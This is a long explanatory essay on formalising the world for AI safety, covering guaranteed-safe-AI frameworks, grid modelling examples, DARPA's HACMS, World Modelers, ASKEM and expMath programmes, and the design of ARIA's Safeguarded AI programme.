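# Institutional designs for formalising the world: ARPA programmes, focused research organisations, standards consortia and open-source foundations

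## What it means to formalise the world, and the work an institution would have to do

World formalisation means writing down knowledge of physical, biological and social systems in a language with exact semantics, so that a machine can check what follows from it. Engineers and scientists already do this for small parts of the world. Aircraft designers, for example, use mathematical models of how a plane responds to its controls, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want to go much further. They propose that an AI agent in charge of, say, a power grid should come with a mathematical proof that its actions stay within agreed limits. Such a proof requires a model of the grid. These models would be large, many experts would have to contribute to them and many organisations would have to trust them, so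 it matters what sort of institution builds and maintains them, and the right choice depends on what the work involves.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They count an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a formal world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions, with the uncertainty stated;
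- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm;
- a verifier, which establishes how far the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best it produces a proof certificate that others can check for themselves. Where no proof is available, it may give an estimated bound on the risk that improves with more computation.

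Without a world model the verifier can only prove things about inputs and outputs, for example that a controller never sends a command above a certain value. It cannot prove anything about what the command does to the grid. With a world model the guarantee takes roughly the following shape. Let M be the set of models that the modellers cannot rule out, π the AI system, φ the specification and δ the largest acceptable probability of harm. The verifier has to show that

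for every m in M, Pr_m(π violates φ) ≤ δ.

The model need not describe everything, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and that it overstate the range of possible effects where it cannot be exact. They also calculate that if the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification inside the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts once a second, on a model with a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, this comes to about 92 per cent over a day and 55 per cent over a week. These are lower bounds, since an error in the model need not lead to harm. Still, a long-running guarantee seems to demand a very accurate model, which may be why the same researchers want operators to monitor a deployed system and hand over to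 a trusted backup when observations stop matching the model.

Human behaviour is probably the hardest thing to include in such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe it both readably and very accurately. They suggest using nondeterminism, which means that the model specifies a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier must show that the system stays safe under all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the set, the fewer actions will pass verification.

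### Learned "world models" are something else

Machine-learning researchers use the same phrase for a different object. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, describe AI systems that learn from video, sensor recordings and records of past actions how an environment changes. The brief sorts them into renderers, which generate what a scene looks like, simulators, which model how it behaves, and planners, which choose actions in it. (The taxonomy is that of Fei-Fei Li, a co-author who also heads World Labs, a company that builds such systems.)

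Renderers are the most commercially mature of these, and their makers optimise for plausibility. A generated building can look sound but lack a stable structure, a problem Zhang and colleagues call the "visual plausibility trap". At its release in 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 kept an explorable scene coherent for only a few minutes before objects shifted or vanished. That figure will date quickly. The brief's more durable finding is that, as of July 2026, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a learned world model for safety-critical use.

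Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would offer. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, one step above having no model. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test it by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at Level 4 there is a formal proof that the models are sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Machine learning can therefore help to produce a formal world model, but a black-box simulator lacks assumptions that an expert can read and a program can use to derive consequences.

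### Why mathematics is the easier case

The obvious precedent for world formalisation is formal mathematics. People write theorems and proofs in a computer language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) note that much of mathematics has now been formalised this way but many practices of mechanical engineering have not, and they propose building a formal model of that discipline.

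A mathematician stipulates the axioms, so a proof checker only has to establish whether the theorem follows. The axioms of an engineering world model, however, are claims about cables, turbines and people, and a proof checker cannot establish whether they are true. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a claim follows from the model, from validation, which checks that the model matches the real system well enough for its intended use. For example, one project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, but the proof would cover only the picking methods that somebody had thought to include in the model.

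The electricity grid provides a large and well-documented case. On 10 August 1996, a disturbance in western North America led to a blackout that affected more than seven million people. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the events in simulation, using the standard database of grid models that the region's planners shared. The simulation did not agree with the recordings, and they had to add several models and modify data before it came close. A valid proof of stability based on the original database could therefore have been wrong about the grid. The repaired model also deserves some caution, because fitting a model to a past event is weaker evidence of its accuracy than predicting a new one.

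Model discrepancy is the difference between what a model predicts and what the real system does, and it affects decisions based on the model. Bob Cummings of NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, said at a workshop that bad models can lead operators to run a grid in an insecure state without intending to. NASPI, an industry group for grid measurement, wrote up the workshop.

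In some fields, validation in the engineer's sense may be impossible. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme on formal modelling, suggests that for climate, epidemiology or macroeconomics, verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A checker could then show that the parts of a model do not contradict one another, which is useful to a scientist but much less than a safety guarantee requires.

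### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad, Dalrymple had earlier named the assumption that a good enough model is possible. His Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the most dangerous period of AI development. The model must also be one that a group of people fully understands, in the way people understand existing science. These two requirements are in tension, because extra accuracy usually means more detail for people to read. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated, but any proposal for formal world models still needs some version of the hypothesis.

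Kolly and Segerie, who wrote a long explanation of the plan in 2023 that Dalrymple proofread, restate the hypothesis in more practical terms. The simulation must be precise enough that good behaviour inside it ensures good behaviour outside, and cheap enough to run that developers can train an AI system on it. (They also report Dalrymple's view that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.) They see several difficulties:

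- Completeness. A sufficient model might need a large part of all human knowledge. Dalrymple's plan leaves out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, on the grounds that a verified AI system would be too cautious to meddle with exotic experiments. Many scales remain, each with its own theory, and no computer can simulate even one room molecule by molecule. How much of the biosphere and of human civilisation the model must include is unclear.
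- Formalisation. Most knowledge sits in prose, diagrams and habit. Somebody has to translate it into computable form, and early work on automatic translation into formal languages offers some hope here.
- The meta-ontology, a common language in which different modelling languages can be expressed and combined. Dalrymple wanted a single formalism to cover several kinds of differential equation with random terms, Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, probabilistic graphical models and probabilistic logic programs.
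- Experts' ability to understand the framework. The plan represents uncertainty by infra-Bayesian methods, which keep a whole set of probability distributions and plan for the worst one in it. Kolly and Segerie cite a claim that only three people in the world fully understood the main exposition of the theory. They also knew of no previous infra-Bayesian simulation.

The last difficulty may matter most for an institution, because grid engineers and biologists would have to check models in a language they did not choose and may not be able to read. Kolly and Segerie mention AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to make the underlying mathematics usable for non-mathematicians, as a sign that good tools could reduce this difficulty.

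Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety method rests on beliefs about the world, which a formal model merely makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. This last argument seems weaker than the others because it supports the existence of an accurate model somewhere inside a machine, while the hypothesis requires one that people can read. The argument about uncertainty also has a limit, since a model with enough uncertainty may support only guarantees too weak to be useful.

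### An example: a controller for an electricity grid

Modelling a single power grid requires much less than modelling the world, and grids are a recurring test case. Kolly and Segerie list smart grids as an early application, right after a toy world based on the video game Super Mario. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes an AI system that would balance supply and demand, decide when to charge and discharge batteries, and react to faults in milliseconds. Its specifications might require that voltage never fall below a set level, or that a certain number of minutes of backup power always remain. A proof that the system meets these specifications would hold only as long as the real grid stayed consistent with the model. There is some demand for such a system. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which works on controlling small devices at the edge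 of the grid, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting AI-based control.

The model behind such a controller would have to contain at least the following.

- The network: which lines connect which points, how much power each can carry, and how voltage responds when flows change.
- Demand, including sudden swings. Forecasters still rely on historical patterns and on human judgement about events such as a big sports broadcast.
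- Weather, which drives both demand and the output of wind and solar plants.
- Equipment failure. Transformers fail through ageing oil, worn insulation and overheating. Failures also coincide with other trouble: Dalrymple's example is a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output.
- Operator behaviour: what people in control rooms do, how quickly, and under which local rules.

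This list is almost certainly too short. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal. Five weeks later, Dalrymple reported that experts at the national grid suspected fluctuating renewable supply and synchronisation problems. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, has since published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blames many interacting factors. They include oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of an alternating current that supports voltage without delivering energy), differing voltage regulation practices, and generators that disconnected or cut their output rapidly. A model limited to line capacities and total demand could not have represented most of these.

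The example also shows why the common language matters, since a proof about the whole grid has to combine different kinds of model. Differential equations suit voltage and frequency, a Markov chain suits the wear of a transformer, a weather forecast is a probability distribution, and operators' actions need a nondeterministic model.

### Five jobs

The work that the grid example calls for divides into five jobs.

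1. Design the language. Somebody has to define the meta-ontology and prove that models written in it combine as they should. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd published in 1970, on which the SQL database industry later grew. The job needs a few people with rare mathematical training, and they may well fail.

2. Build the tools. Modellers need editors, proof checkers and a version-control system that records who changed what and which experts approved it. Ammann's programme wants a store that can refuse a new entry unless a valid proof comes with it. Most of this is software engineering.

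3. Write the domain models. For a grid this falls to power engineers, meteorologists and control-room staff, probably with AI systems writing first drafts. Kolly and Segerie describe a scheme in which complex models grow by small patches, each of which a single expert in the field can fully understand. The number of contributors could become very large.

4. Validate them. After 1996 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the north-western United States, found that its models could not predict the voltage changes that had led to the blackout. As *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) recounts, the regional coordinating council then required power plants to undergo performance tests, with compulsory updates every five years, and fed the results into model validation. Work of this sort needs access to the physical plant and some authority over its owners.

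5. Maintain them for decades. A theorem stays proved, whereas a grid gains batteries and loses power stations, and its model goes stale. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reviewed the 1996 failure and doubted that voluntary reliability organisations could sustain technical work of this kind when utility staff from outside those organisations did most of it. Ammann lists a similar worry among her programme's open questions: how to look after an open-source commons once the programme closes at the end of 2027.

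Designing the language and building the first tools are finite projects, but validation and maintenance continue indefinitely, as does writing models while the systems keep changing. One organisation may struggle to do both kinds of work well.

### Four vehicles and a first guess

Four kinds of organisation are plausible candidates. The match between vehicles and jobs below is a hypothesis, drawn only from how each is built.

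- An ARPA-style programme, on the pattern of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a time-limited portfolio of contracts which one empowered programme director chooses, redirects and stops. It appears suited to designing the language, where several approaches should compete and most may fail, and to the first experimental tools.
- A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team, run like a start-up, that builds one defined public good. It appears suited to turning prototype tools into dependable ones and to writing a first substantial library for one domain, such as the grid.
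- A standards consortium is a membership body that agrees, publishes and revises shared specifications by a formal procedure. It appears suited to keeping the language stable once rival companies depend on it, and perhaps to setting the tests that a model must pass.
- An open-source foundation is a non-profit that holds the assets, funds and rules of a project which its contributors maintain in the open. It appears suited to long maintenance and to absorbing domain models from many hands.

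Validation fits this scheme badly. A programme or an FRO can pay for a round of tests, a consortium can specify the tests, and a foundation can publish the results. But none of them owns a power station or can ordinarily compel the owner of one to run a test every five years.

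## ARPA-style programmes: how they work and what DARPA's modelling programmes achieved

The ARPA model of research funding dates from 1958, when the US government set up the agency now called DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model spread to other parts of the federal government over the following decades. The British agency ARIA uses it for Ammann's Safeguarded AI programme. DARPA has already funded verified vehicle software and machine-assembled models of food crises and epidemics, so its record is more informative about world formalisation than general arguments about research funding are.

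### The case for one empowered director

A conventional public funder asks a panel to score proposals one at a time. Nobody on the panel is responsible for whether the winning projects fit together, and panels tend to be cautious. *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), a think-tank paper from the Institute for Progress, reports that studies have found federal funding decisions to be risk-averse even when the mandate is to fund innovative research.

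An ARPA-style agency gives the same people control over funding and research design. Azoulay and colleagues propose that the model's two key elements are administrative flexibility and wide authority for programme directors to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. The Institute for Progress paper notes that Arati Prabhakar, who used to run DARPA, also considers the authority of its programme managers a big part of why the model works. She is not a neutral witness, but the argument is easy to apply to world formalisation. A panel that funded ten good modelling groups would probably get ten incompatible languages. A director can build the whole programme around one thesis, for example that a single language can combine models of power flow, weather and equipment failure.

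The other features follow from that authority. The director divides the work into technical areas that run in parallel, so the people who design the language hear complaints early from the people who write models in it. She can pay several teams to try different approaches when the best one is unknown. She can hire a separate team to test the results, since the builders are poor judges of their own work. At the end of each phase, she can move money to the work that is going well and stop the rest. The fixed end date is meant to prevent a failing programme from continuing only because people's jobs depend on it.

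These phase gates can be quite severe. In April 2026 DARPA published a call for a 34-month programme on the mathematics of communication between AI agents, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026). The first phase lasts 16 months, but from month ten teams will either wrap up their work or begin the transition to what comes next, so they seem to have about nine months to show that they deserve more money.

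Azoulay and colleagues also argue that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on technologies at the start of their S-curve, within an inefficient innovation system. (Technologies typically follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off.) Designing a common modelling language fits this description well because it has a clear purpose, the technology is young, and no single company could capture most of the benefit. The model is poorly suited to maintaining a mature library of grid models, since most of that work is routine. This argument about fit does not measure how much better an ARPA-style agency does than a conventional funder given the same problem.

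### HACMS: verified software that professionals tried to hack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is the clearest success among the programmes relevant here, and it shows how the mechanism works from thesis to handover. Brookings' *Pentagon looks to fix pervasive vulnerability in drones* described it at the outset as a four-year, $60 million effort led by the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), the final report on the programme's aerial half, covers August 2012 to April 2017.

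The thesis was that formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving things about it, could make vehicles far harder to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) says that two existing pieces of software were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. One was seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The other was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Both showed that such proofs were possible, so DARPA was betting that others could build on them. It is less clear what would provide similar evidence for world formalisation.

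All three of those writers managed HACMS at some point. One director with one thesis is a simplification even in this case, since the thesis had to last through changes of manager within five years.

An air team and a ground team did the work. The air team had $18 million for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota integrated the formal analyses, Galois generated the flight-control code, Trustworthy Systems supplied the operating system, and Boeing provided real-life problems. The ground team worked on military trucks and robots.

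The programme paired each open vehicle with a restricted one. The air team had a hobbyist quadcopter, which every researcher could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could access. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the helicopter. A programme on electricity grids could copy this arrangement, with a public test grid for the researchers and a confidential one for the operator's own staff.

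A Red Team of professional hackers tested the vehicles before the researchers changed anything and again after each of three 18-month phases. The team had the source code and documentation, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they sat in on design meetings. The results were as follows.

- **Baseline.** After six weeks of study the Red Team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the machine themselves. They took control of the helicopter easily too.
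- **Phase 1.** The air team rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message to reach it would eventually take effect. The Red Team spent another six weeks and failed to break in. The new version did lack some functions of the old one, including about a fifth of its GPS waypoint navigation.
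- **Phase 2.** The researchers used seL4 to separate the critical software from an unverified camera application, and gave the Red Team full administrator rights on the camera side. The attackers destroyed the camera application in flight but could not get out of its partition. Boeing flew the helicopter with the new software 18 months ahead of plan, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.
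- **Phase 3.** The team added a verified geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area even if someone has planted malicious code on board. They also studied how to use the methods on ground robots, transport vehicles, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites.

Few research programmes publish a before-and-after comparison this good, but it has limits. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that needed physical access, and a Red Team's failure over six weeks does not show that no attack exists. According to Atherton's *How DARPA Is Prepping For The Next Cyberwar*, Prabhakar said at the time that the system was "not unhackable completely", though the proofs had closed certain pathways. DARPA's later case study, *HACMS*, makes the bolder claim that nobody has yet hacked it. Fisher and colleagues do not describe any team losing its funding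 during the programme, so HACMS provides little evidence that the power to stop work is valuable.

CompCert's bugs may matter more for world formalisation than the helicopter. Fisher and colleagues recount how John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, ran randomised tests on C compilers and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, despite its proof. These bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware, and the proof had made assumptions about both. The proof was valid, but part of the model was wrong. The grid planners' model was also wrong in 1996, though a grid, unlike a processor, is not a designed object with a manual.

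Fisher and colleagues list developing and validating models of real systems, such as a processor's instruction set, among the remaining challenges. They note that such models take a lot of labour to build but that many applications can benefit from them. HACMS shows that an ARPA-style programme can deliver verification on a demanding schedule. It provides less evidence about validation, because most of the "world" in its chosen problem was software that the teams could rewrite.

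### World Modelers: causal models of food crises

DARPA's World Modelers programme aimed to integrate qualitative causal analyses with quantitative models and data to understand complicated national security questions, according to the agency's *World Modelers* page. DARPA wanted to connect dozens of models by thousands of pathways, orders of magnitude more than was possible at the time, and to produce projections in weeks or even hours instead of months or years. The first use case was food insecurity, which depends on climate, water, soil, markets and physical security.

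Eight teams took part, and their first challenge was to predict food shortages in South Sudan (University of Pittsburgh, 2018). The Pittsburgh team planned to use news sources and reports as well as numerical data, and to automate the design of the causal models. Other teams linked existing models of crops, transport and household consumption. DARPA does not seem to have published a total budget, but some awards indicate the scale. A project led from the University of Southern California received $13 million over four years, and Charles River Analytics announced in *SAUCE and Security* a four-year contract worth over $4.4 million to analyse uncertainty in causal models.

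No measured result comparable to the HACMS tests appears to be public, whether a forecast scored against what happened or a comparison with the judgement of food-security analysts. The programme's design may partly explain this. Its questions looked one to five years ahead, so a team on a four-year contract could have checked few of its mature forecasts before its funding ended. Sparse data were a further problem, because they make it hard both to build a model and to test it. American Institutes for Research's *DARPA World Modelers* lists them among the obstacles to analysis in East Africa.

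This suggests that phase gates need a test that can produce a result within the phase. Testing a drone by attacking it takes six weeks, which is short enough. A model of a grid's response to faults might also be testable in time, since disturbances happen often and instruments record them. Models of famine or the climate mostly would not be, and a director would then have to judge progress by intermediate signs, such as how many models the teams had connected, which are weak evidence of accuracy.

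Some of the World Modelers software survived. Columbia University's part of the programme ran from December 2018 to February 2022 and produced a platform for research analysts. Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning* now lists the project as inactive. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers an open-source platform that couples models of farming, households and transport. CSIRO's *Linking agriculture household and transport modelling for national Food Security* explains that the platform began with work on the Horn of Africa under World Modelers and can estimate, for example, how a road closure would affect food transport. CSIRO, which has its own interest in agricultural modelling, has therefore kept one useful component available, but not the integrated system DARPA had wanted.

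### ASKEM: models that keep their assumptions attached

Of the three programmes, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM) comes closest to world formalisation. It began as a response to the loss of information in ordinary modelling pipelines. According to DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling*, these pipelines fail to keep the inputs, assumptions and choices that went into a model, so the resulting simulators are opaque and hard for experts to maintain when knowledge changes.

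The programme grew out of a smaller effort called ASKE. DARPA (2021) reported that the company Galois had used ASKE tools to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions, so that local planners could see which model best estimated demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. A group at Harvard Medical School generated lists of candidate drugs and gene targets for laboratory experiments, and DARPA described the early results for two compounds as positive. These were demonstrations during an emergency, not controlled tests, but they were enough for DARPA to fund a larger programme.

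Such an agency can move fast. DARPA published its call for proposals, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), on 2 December 2021 and gave applicants until 7 February 2022. DARPA (2022) announced the teams on 23 September 2022, less than ten months after the call. Nine teams were working on epidemics and space weather, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Chooses Research Teams to Develop Models and Simulators for Data Management*. ExecutiveGov (2022), a trade publication, reported that the programme had four technical areas and two phases of 21 months each, and that the first phase was to make expert models more accurate, timely and maintainable.

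The intended product was a set of tools that would let experts reuse and adapt large collections of models and trace each model back to its sources and assumptions. Such tools would cover much of what a library of formal world models needs from its software. They are weaker in one respect, because a record of where an assumption came from does not prove anything about the system, but a validator could use that record to decide which assumption to check first.

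ASKEM's two 21-month phases, counted from the announcement, would have ended around spring 2026. DARPA keeps a public project site for the programme, but no evaluation of the finished tools seems to be available, and it is unclear who maintains them now. DARPA considered the problem worth a full programme, but there is little evidence yet on whether the programme solved it.

### expMath: a test of automatic formalisation

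DARPA's current formal mathematics programme, *expMath* (Exponentiating Mathematics), could supply a tool that world formalisation needs. It aims to build an AI co-author that can propose and prove useful abstractions. Some teams are developing AI that breaks problems into parts and translates in both directions between ordinary mathematical prose and formal code. Separate teams evaluate the systems against professional-level mathematics, which gives the programme a version of the independent tester.

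Translating formal code back into prose may be more valuable for world models than the reverse, because it would help experts in each field check the models. It is unclear how well a system trained on mathematics would handle an engineer's manual.

DARPA issued the call *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* in April 2025. HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks government contracts, says the programme is planned to run for 36 months from 1 January 2026, with progress evaluations every six months. UCLA, which holds a $5 million contract, reports that DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on 21 March. Only about half a year has passed since then, so none of the work has yet had to continue without the funding.

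### Prototypes without stewards

Sceptics of the ARPA model object that a programme of three to five years ends with a prototype that nobody is responsible for. World Modelers largely fits this pattern, and ASKEM may too. HACMS looks like a counterexample because people still use and maintain seL4, but the details make it a less reassuring one.

HACMS created neither the seL4 kernel nor the foundation that now looks after it. The kernel's developers worked at an Australian public research organisation that became part of CSIRO, and most of their funding came from DARPA and industry, according to linux.conf.au's *The seL4 Foundation*. In April 2020, three years after HACMS ended, they set up the seL4 Foundation under the Linux Foundation, partly so that the kernel would not depend on a single organisation. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* records that the former HACMS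 manager John Launchbury joined the board, though this did not commit DARPA to funding the foundation.

Thirteen months later CSIRO dropped the team. People involved told InnovationAus that funding would be much harder to attract and that talent would leave. The University of New South Wales stepped in within two weeks, but with only six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. Gernot Heiser, the foundation's chair, said that creating it had ensured seL4 would survive, in remarks quoted in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. In September 2021 he wrote in *Where is seL4 Heading?*, on his blog microkerneldude, that new members had helped raise the foundation's budget tenfold. The seL4 Foundation has since endorsed a company, Proofcraft, for commercial support and verification, and an Australian research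 grant has paid for new proofs. seL4 did find a steward, but that depended on its developers' foresight and almost happened too late.

Defenders of the model can reply that a director can contract transition partners, the organisations meant to use the results, from the start. HACMS did this, with Boeing in the air team and the US Army's vehicle research centre in the ground team. DARPA later paid Rockwell Collins to apply the technology to Navy programmes, as reported in Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*. The descriptions of World Modelers mention its users only in general terms, as analysts and policymakers. The difference in what survived from the two programmes is at least consistent with the reply, but two programmes are a small sample and HACMS had the easier problem.

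Even with partners, adoption was slow. In response to HACMS, Congress told the Defense Department to study such methods, which Fisher counts as a success, but it did not require anyone to use them. Eight years after the programme ended, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) was still urging the armed services to adopt the tools. It attributes reluctance to the expertise the methods demand, the time training takes, and tools that are less polished than ordinary ones. DARPA has responded with further programmes, including PROVERS, which is meant to help non-experts. The agency can in effect act as a steward by funding successive programmes, but each one needs a new manager who wants it.

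The reply also conflates a transition partner with a steward. A transition partner takes what it needs for its own product. Boeing had good reason to look after its helicopter but no duty to other users of seL4. The steward of a library of world models would have to serve rival utilities, regulators and AI companies, most of which took no part in the programme. A director could provide for such a steward in the call by requiring open licences, naming a receiving body before the last phase, paying for its first years and releasing the final money only once that body could rebuild and revise the models without the original teams. None of the DARPA programmes described here appears to have done so. Directors have little incentive to do it, because the agency judges them by technical breakthroughs and they would have to spend part of a fixed budget on maintenance while the research was still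 unfinished.

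## The closest attempt so far: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the only one of these ARPA-style programmes that set out to build formal world models for AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed it with £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Since then, ARIA has cancelled the programme's largest award, changed its director and moved its main applications from physical systems such as power grids to cybersecurity. This makes the programme a test of a director's power to stop work, which HACMS was not.

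### The design of 2024

Dalrymple (2023) suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let society benefit from powerful AI without harm. In February 2024 Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as programme director, published a thesis that turned this suggestion into a plan. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that predicts the real-world effects of another AI agent's actions and lets the agent act only within agreed limits.

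Dalrymple expected three objections and set up a technical area to refute each of them.

- Some people think that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The tooling area would build software with which experts who are not mathematicians could model their own systems and link them to other people's models. A lockdown in a model of an epidemic, for instance, should change demand in a model of the grid.
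- Others accept that such specifications are possible but doubt that an AI system with proofs could compete with one without. The machine-learning area would train a controller for a complex simulated system, prove bounds on its risk, and show that it performed better than uncertified controllers.
- A last group expects industry to adopt mainstream AI whatever researchers prove. The applications area would try to get at least one organisation to run a verified system in production.

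He also wanted the demonstrations to change the prevailing view of how long this slower route would take and how much value it would yield. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the main players in AI would find it rational to agree on the route if it took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He put the prevailing view at about 30 years and 3 per cent. A working grid controller would therefore have been useful as evidence as well as a product.

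The areas differed a lot in size and in what ARIA expected from them.

| Area | Scale | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | 22 projects | One definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the languages for models, specifications and proof certificates |
| Tooling: software and interfaces | 3 to 6 teams sharing £14.2m | Proof checking, version control, and screens on which experts write and review models |
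| Tooling: social questions | 2 to 4 teams | Procedures for choosing specifications and acceptable risks |
| Machine learning | 1 non-profit with £18m, after £1m of planning grants | AI that helps to write models, reason with them and train verified controllers |
| Applications | 9 teams at first, then 2 to 4 | Products or pilots in real use by the end of 2027 |

The 22 theory projects in Ammann's programme start from very different ways of describing a system, such as Petri nets and event structures. Dalrymple asked for a meta-ontology in which others could build vocabularies for their own fields, rather than an agreed list of the kinds of things in the world. He shared the AI researcher Richard Sutton's view that the world is too complex for people to hard-code. Each group would begin with one or two problems and might change course every quarter or even every month. ARIA would judge the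 groups largely by how much they had built on one another's work.

This kind of management should stop the 22 projects in Ammann's programme from each developing an incompatible language. A 2025 timetable had the theorists delivering the finished definition in September 2026. In August ARIA still described it as an intended output, and seven of the projects had closed, though they may simply have finished.

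The software was closer to ordinary contract work. *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, gives terms of 27 months for the infrastructure and 30 months for the interfaces, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12 months.

ARIA began its work on applications broadly, with nine teams in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The teams were to find out what users needed and draft models by hand before the tools existed. Ammann's programme reports that one team, led from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described.

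Dalrymple's thesis limited the programme to fields where the science was settled, good measurements were possible, and the outcome did not depend too heavily on small differences at the start. Ideally, the problem would be hard only because it had many interacting parts. These are sensible rules for a programme of three and a half years, but even complete success would have given little evidence about whether the approach could work for famine or macroeconomics, where experts disagree about the causes.

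ARIA planned a public set of tools for writing world models, but not a public library of the models themselves. Under its intellectual property rules, tooling was to be open source by default, with no patents unless the holder pledged not to use them aggressively, because Dalrymple hoped that rival developers would one day use the same platform to check each other's certificates. Teams working on applications, however, could keep ownership of their work, including the domain models.

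### The non-profit that ARIA wanted to create

For machine learning, ARIA wanted to found a new organisation or attach one to an existing body. The award would have taken almost a third of the programme's money. ARIA's April 2025 call set out a competition in two phases:

1. Up to five teams of one or two full-time people would share £1m and spend three and a half months writing a plan. They could meet Dalrymple and the programme's scientific director, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, at least twice.
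2. In a second round, open to everybody, ARIA would choose one proposal of 30 to 50 pages and pay the winner £18m for work from about the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to show conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, which is 20 per cent of ARIA's contribution.

ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

The winner would have adapted existing frontier AI models to four connected tasks. The first was to help experts turn their knowledge into formal models that others could audit, for instance by extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings. The other three were to reason consistently from a finished formal model, verify that a plan met its specification, and train controllers that hand over to a more cautious backup when verification fails.

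A method for producing AI systems that reliably meet any specification would also work for somebody with a harmful specification. ARIA therefore required the organisation doing this work to be a UK-based non-profit, with excellent computer security and a diverse board whose sole mission was to make decisions about development and release in the interest of society. It excluded for-profit companies, and universities that wanted to host the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Both could still set up an affiliated non-profit, as long as it had its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what universities might create.

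ARIA said that it did not know what the best governance would look like. It asked applicants to answer a long list of questions, including the following.

- Which legal form would stop the prospect of profit from compromising the mission? (A trust, a charitable foundation and a community interest company limited by guarantee were among ARIA's suggestions.) How could the founders make features such as non-profit status as hard as possible to change?
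- What powers would the board have, how would it replace its members, and what would give them an incentive to do their duty under the charter?
- Where would money come from in the long term, so that the organisation could become independent of ARIA? How would it obtain enough computing power without giving the supplier influence over its decisions?
- When would it patent an invention, keep it secret or release it? How would it make sure that its inventions never left through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence?
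- Which parts of the work needed the most protection from theft, and how would the organisation provide it?
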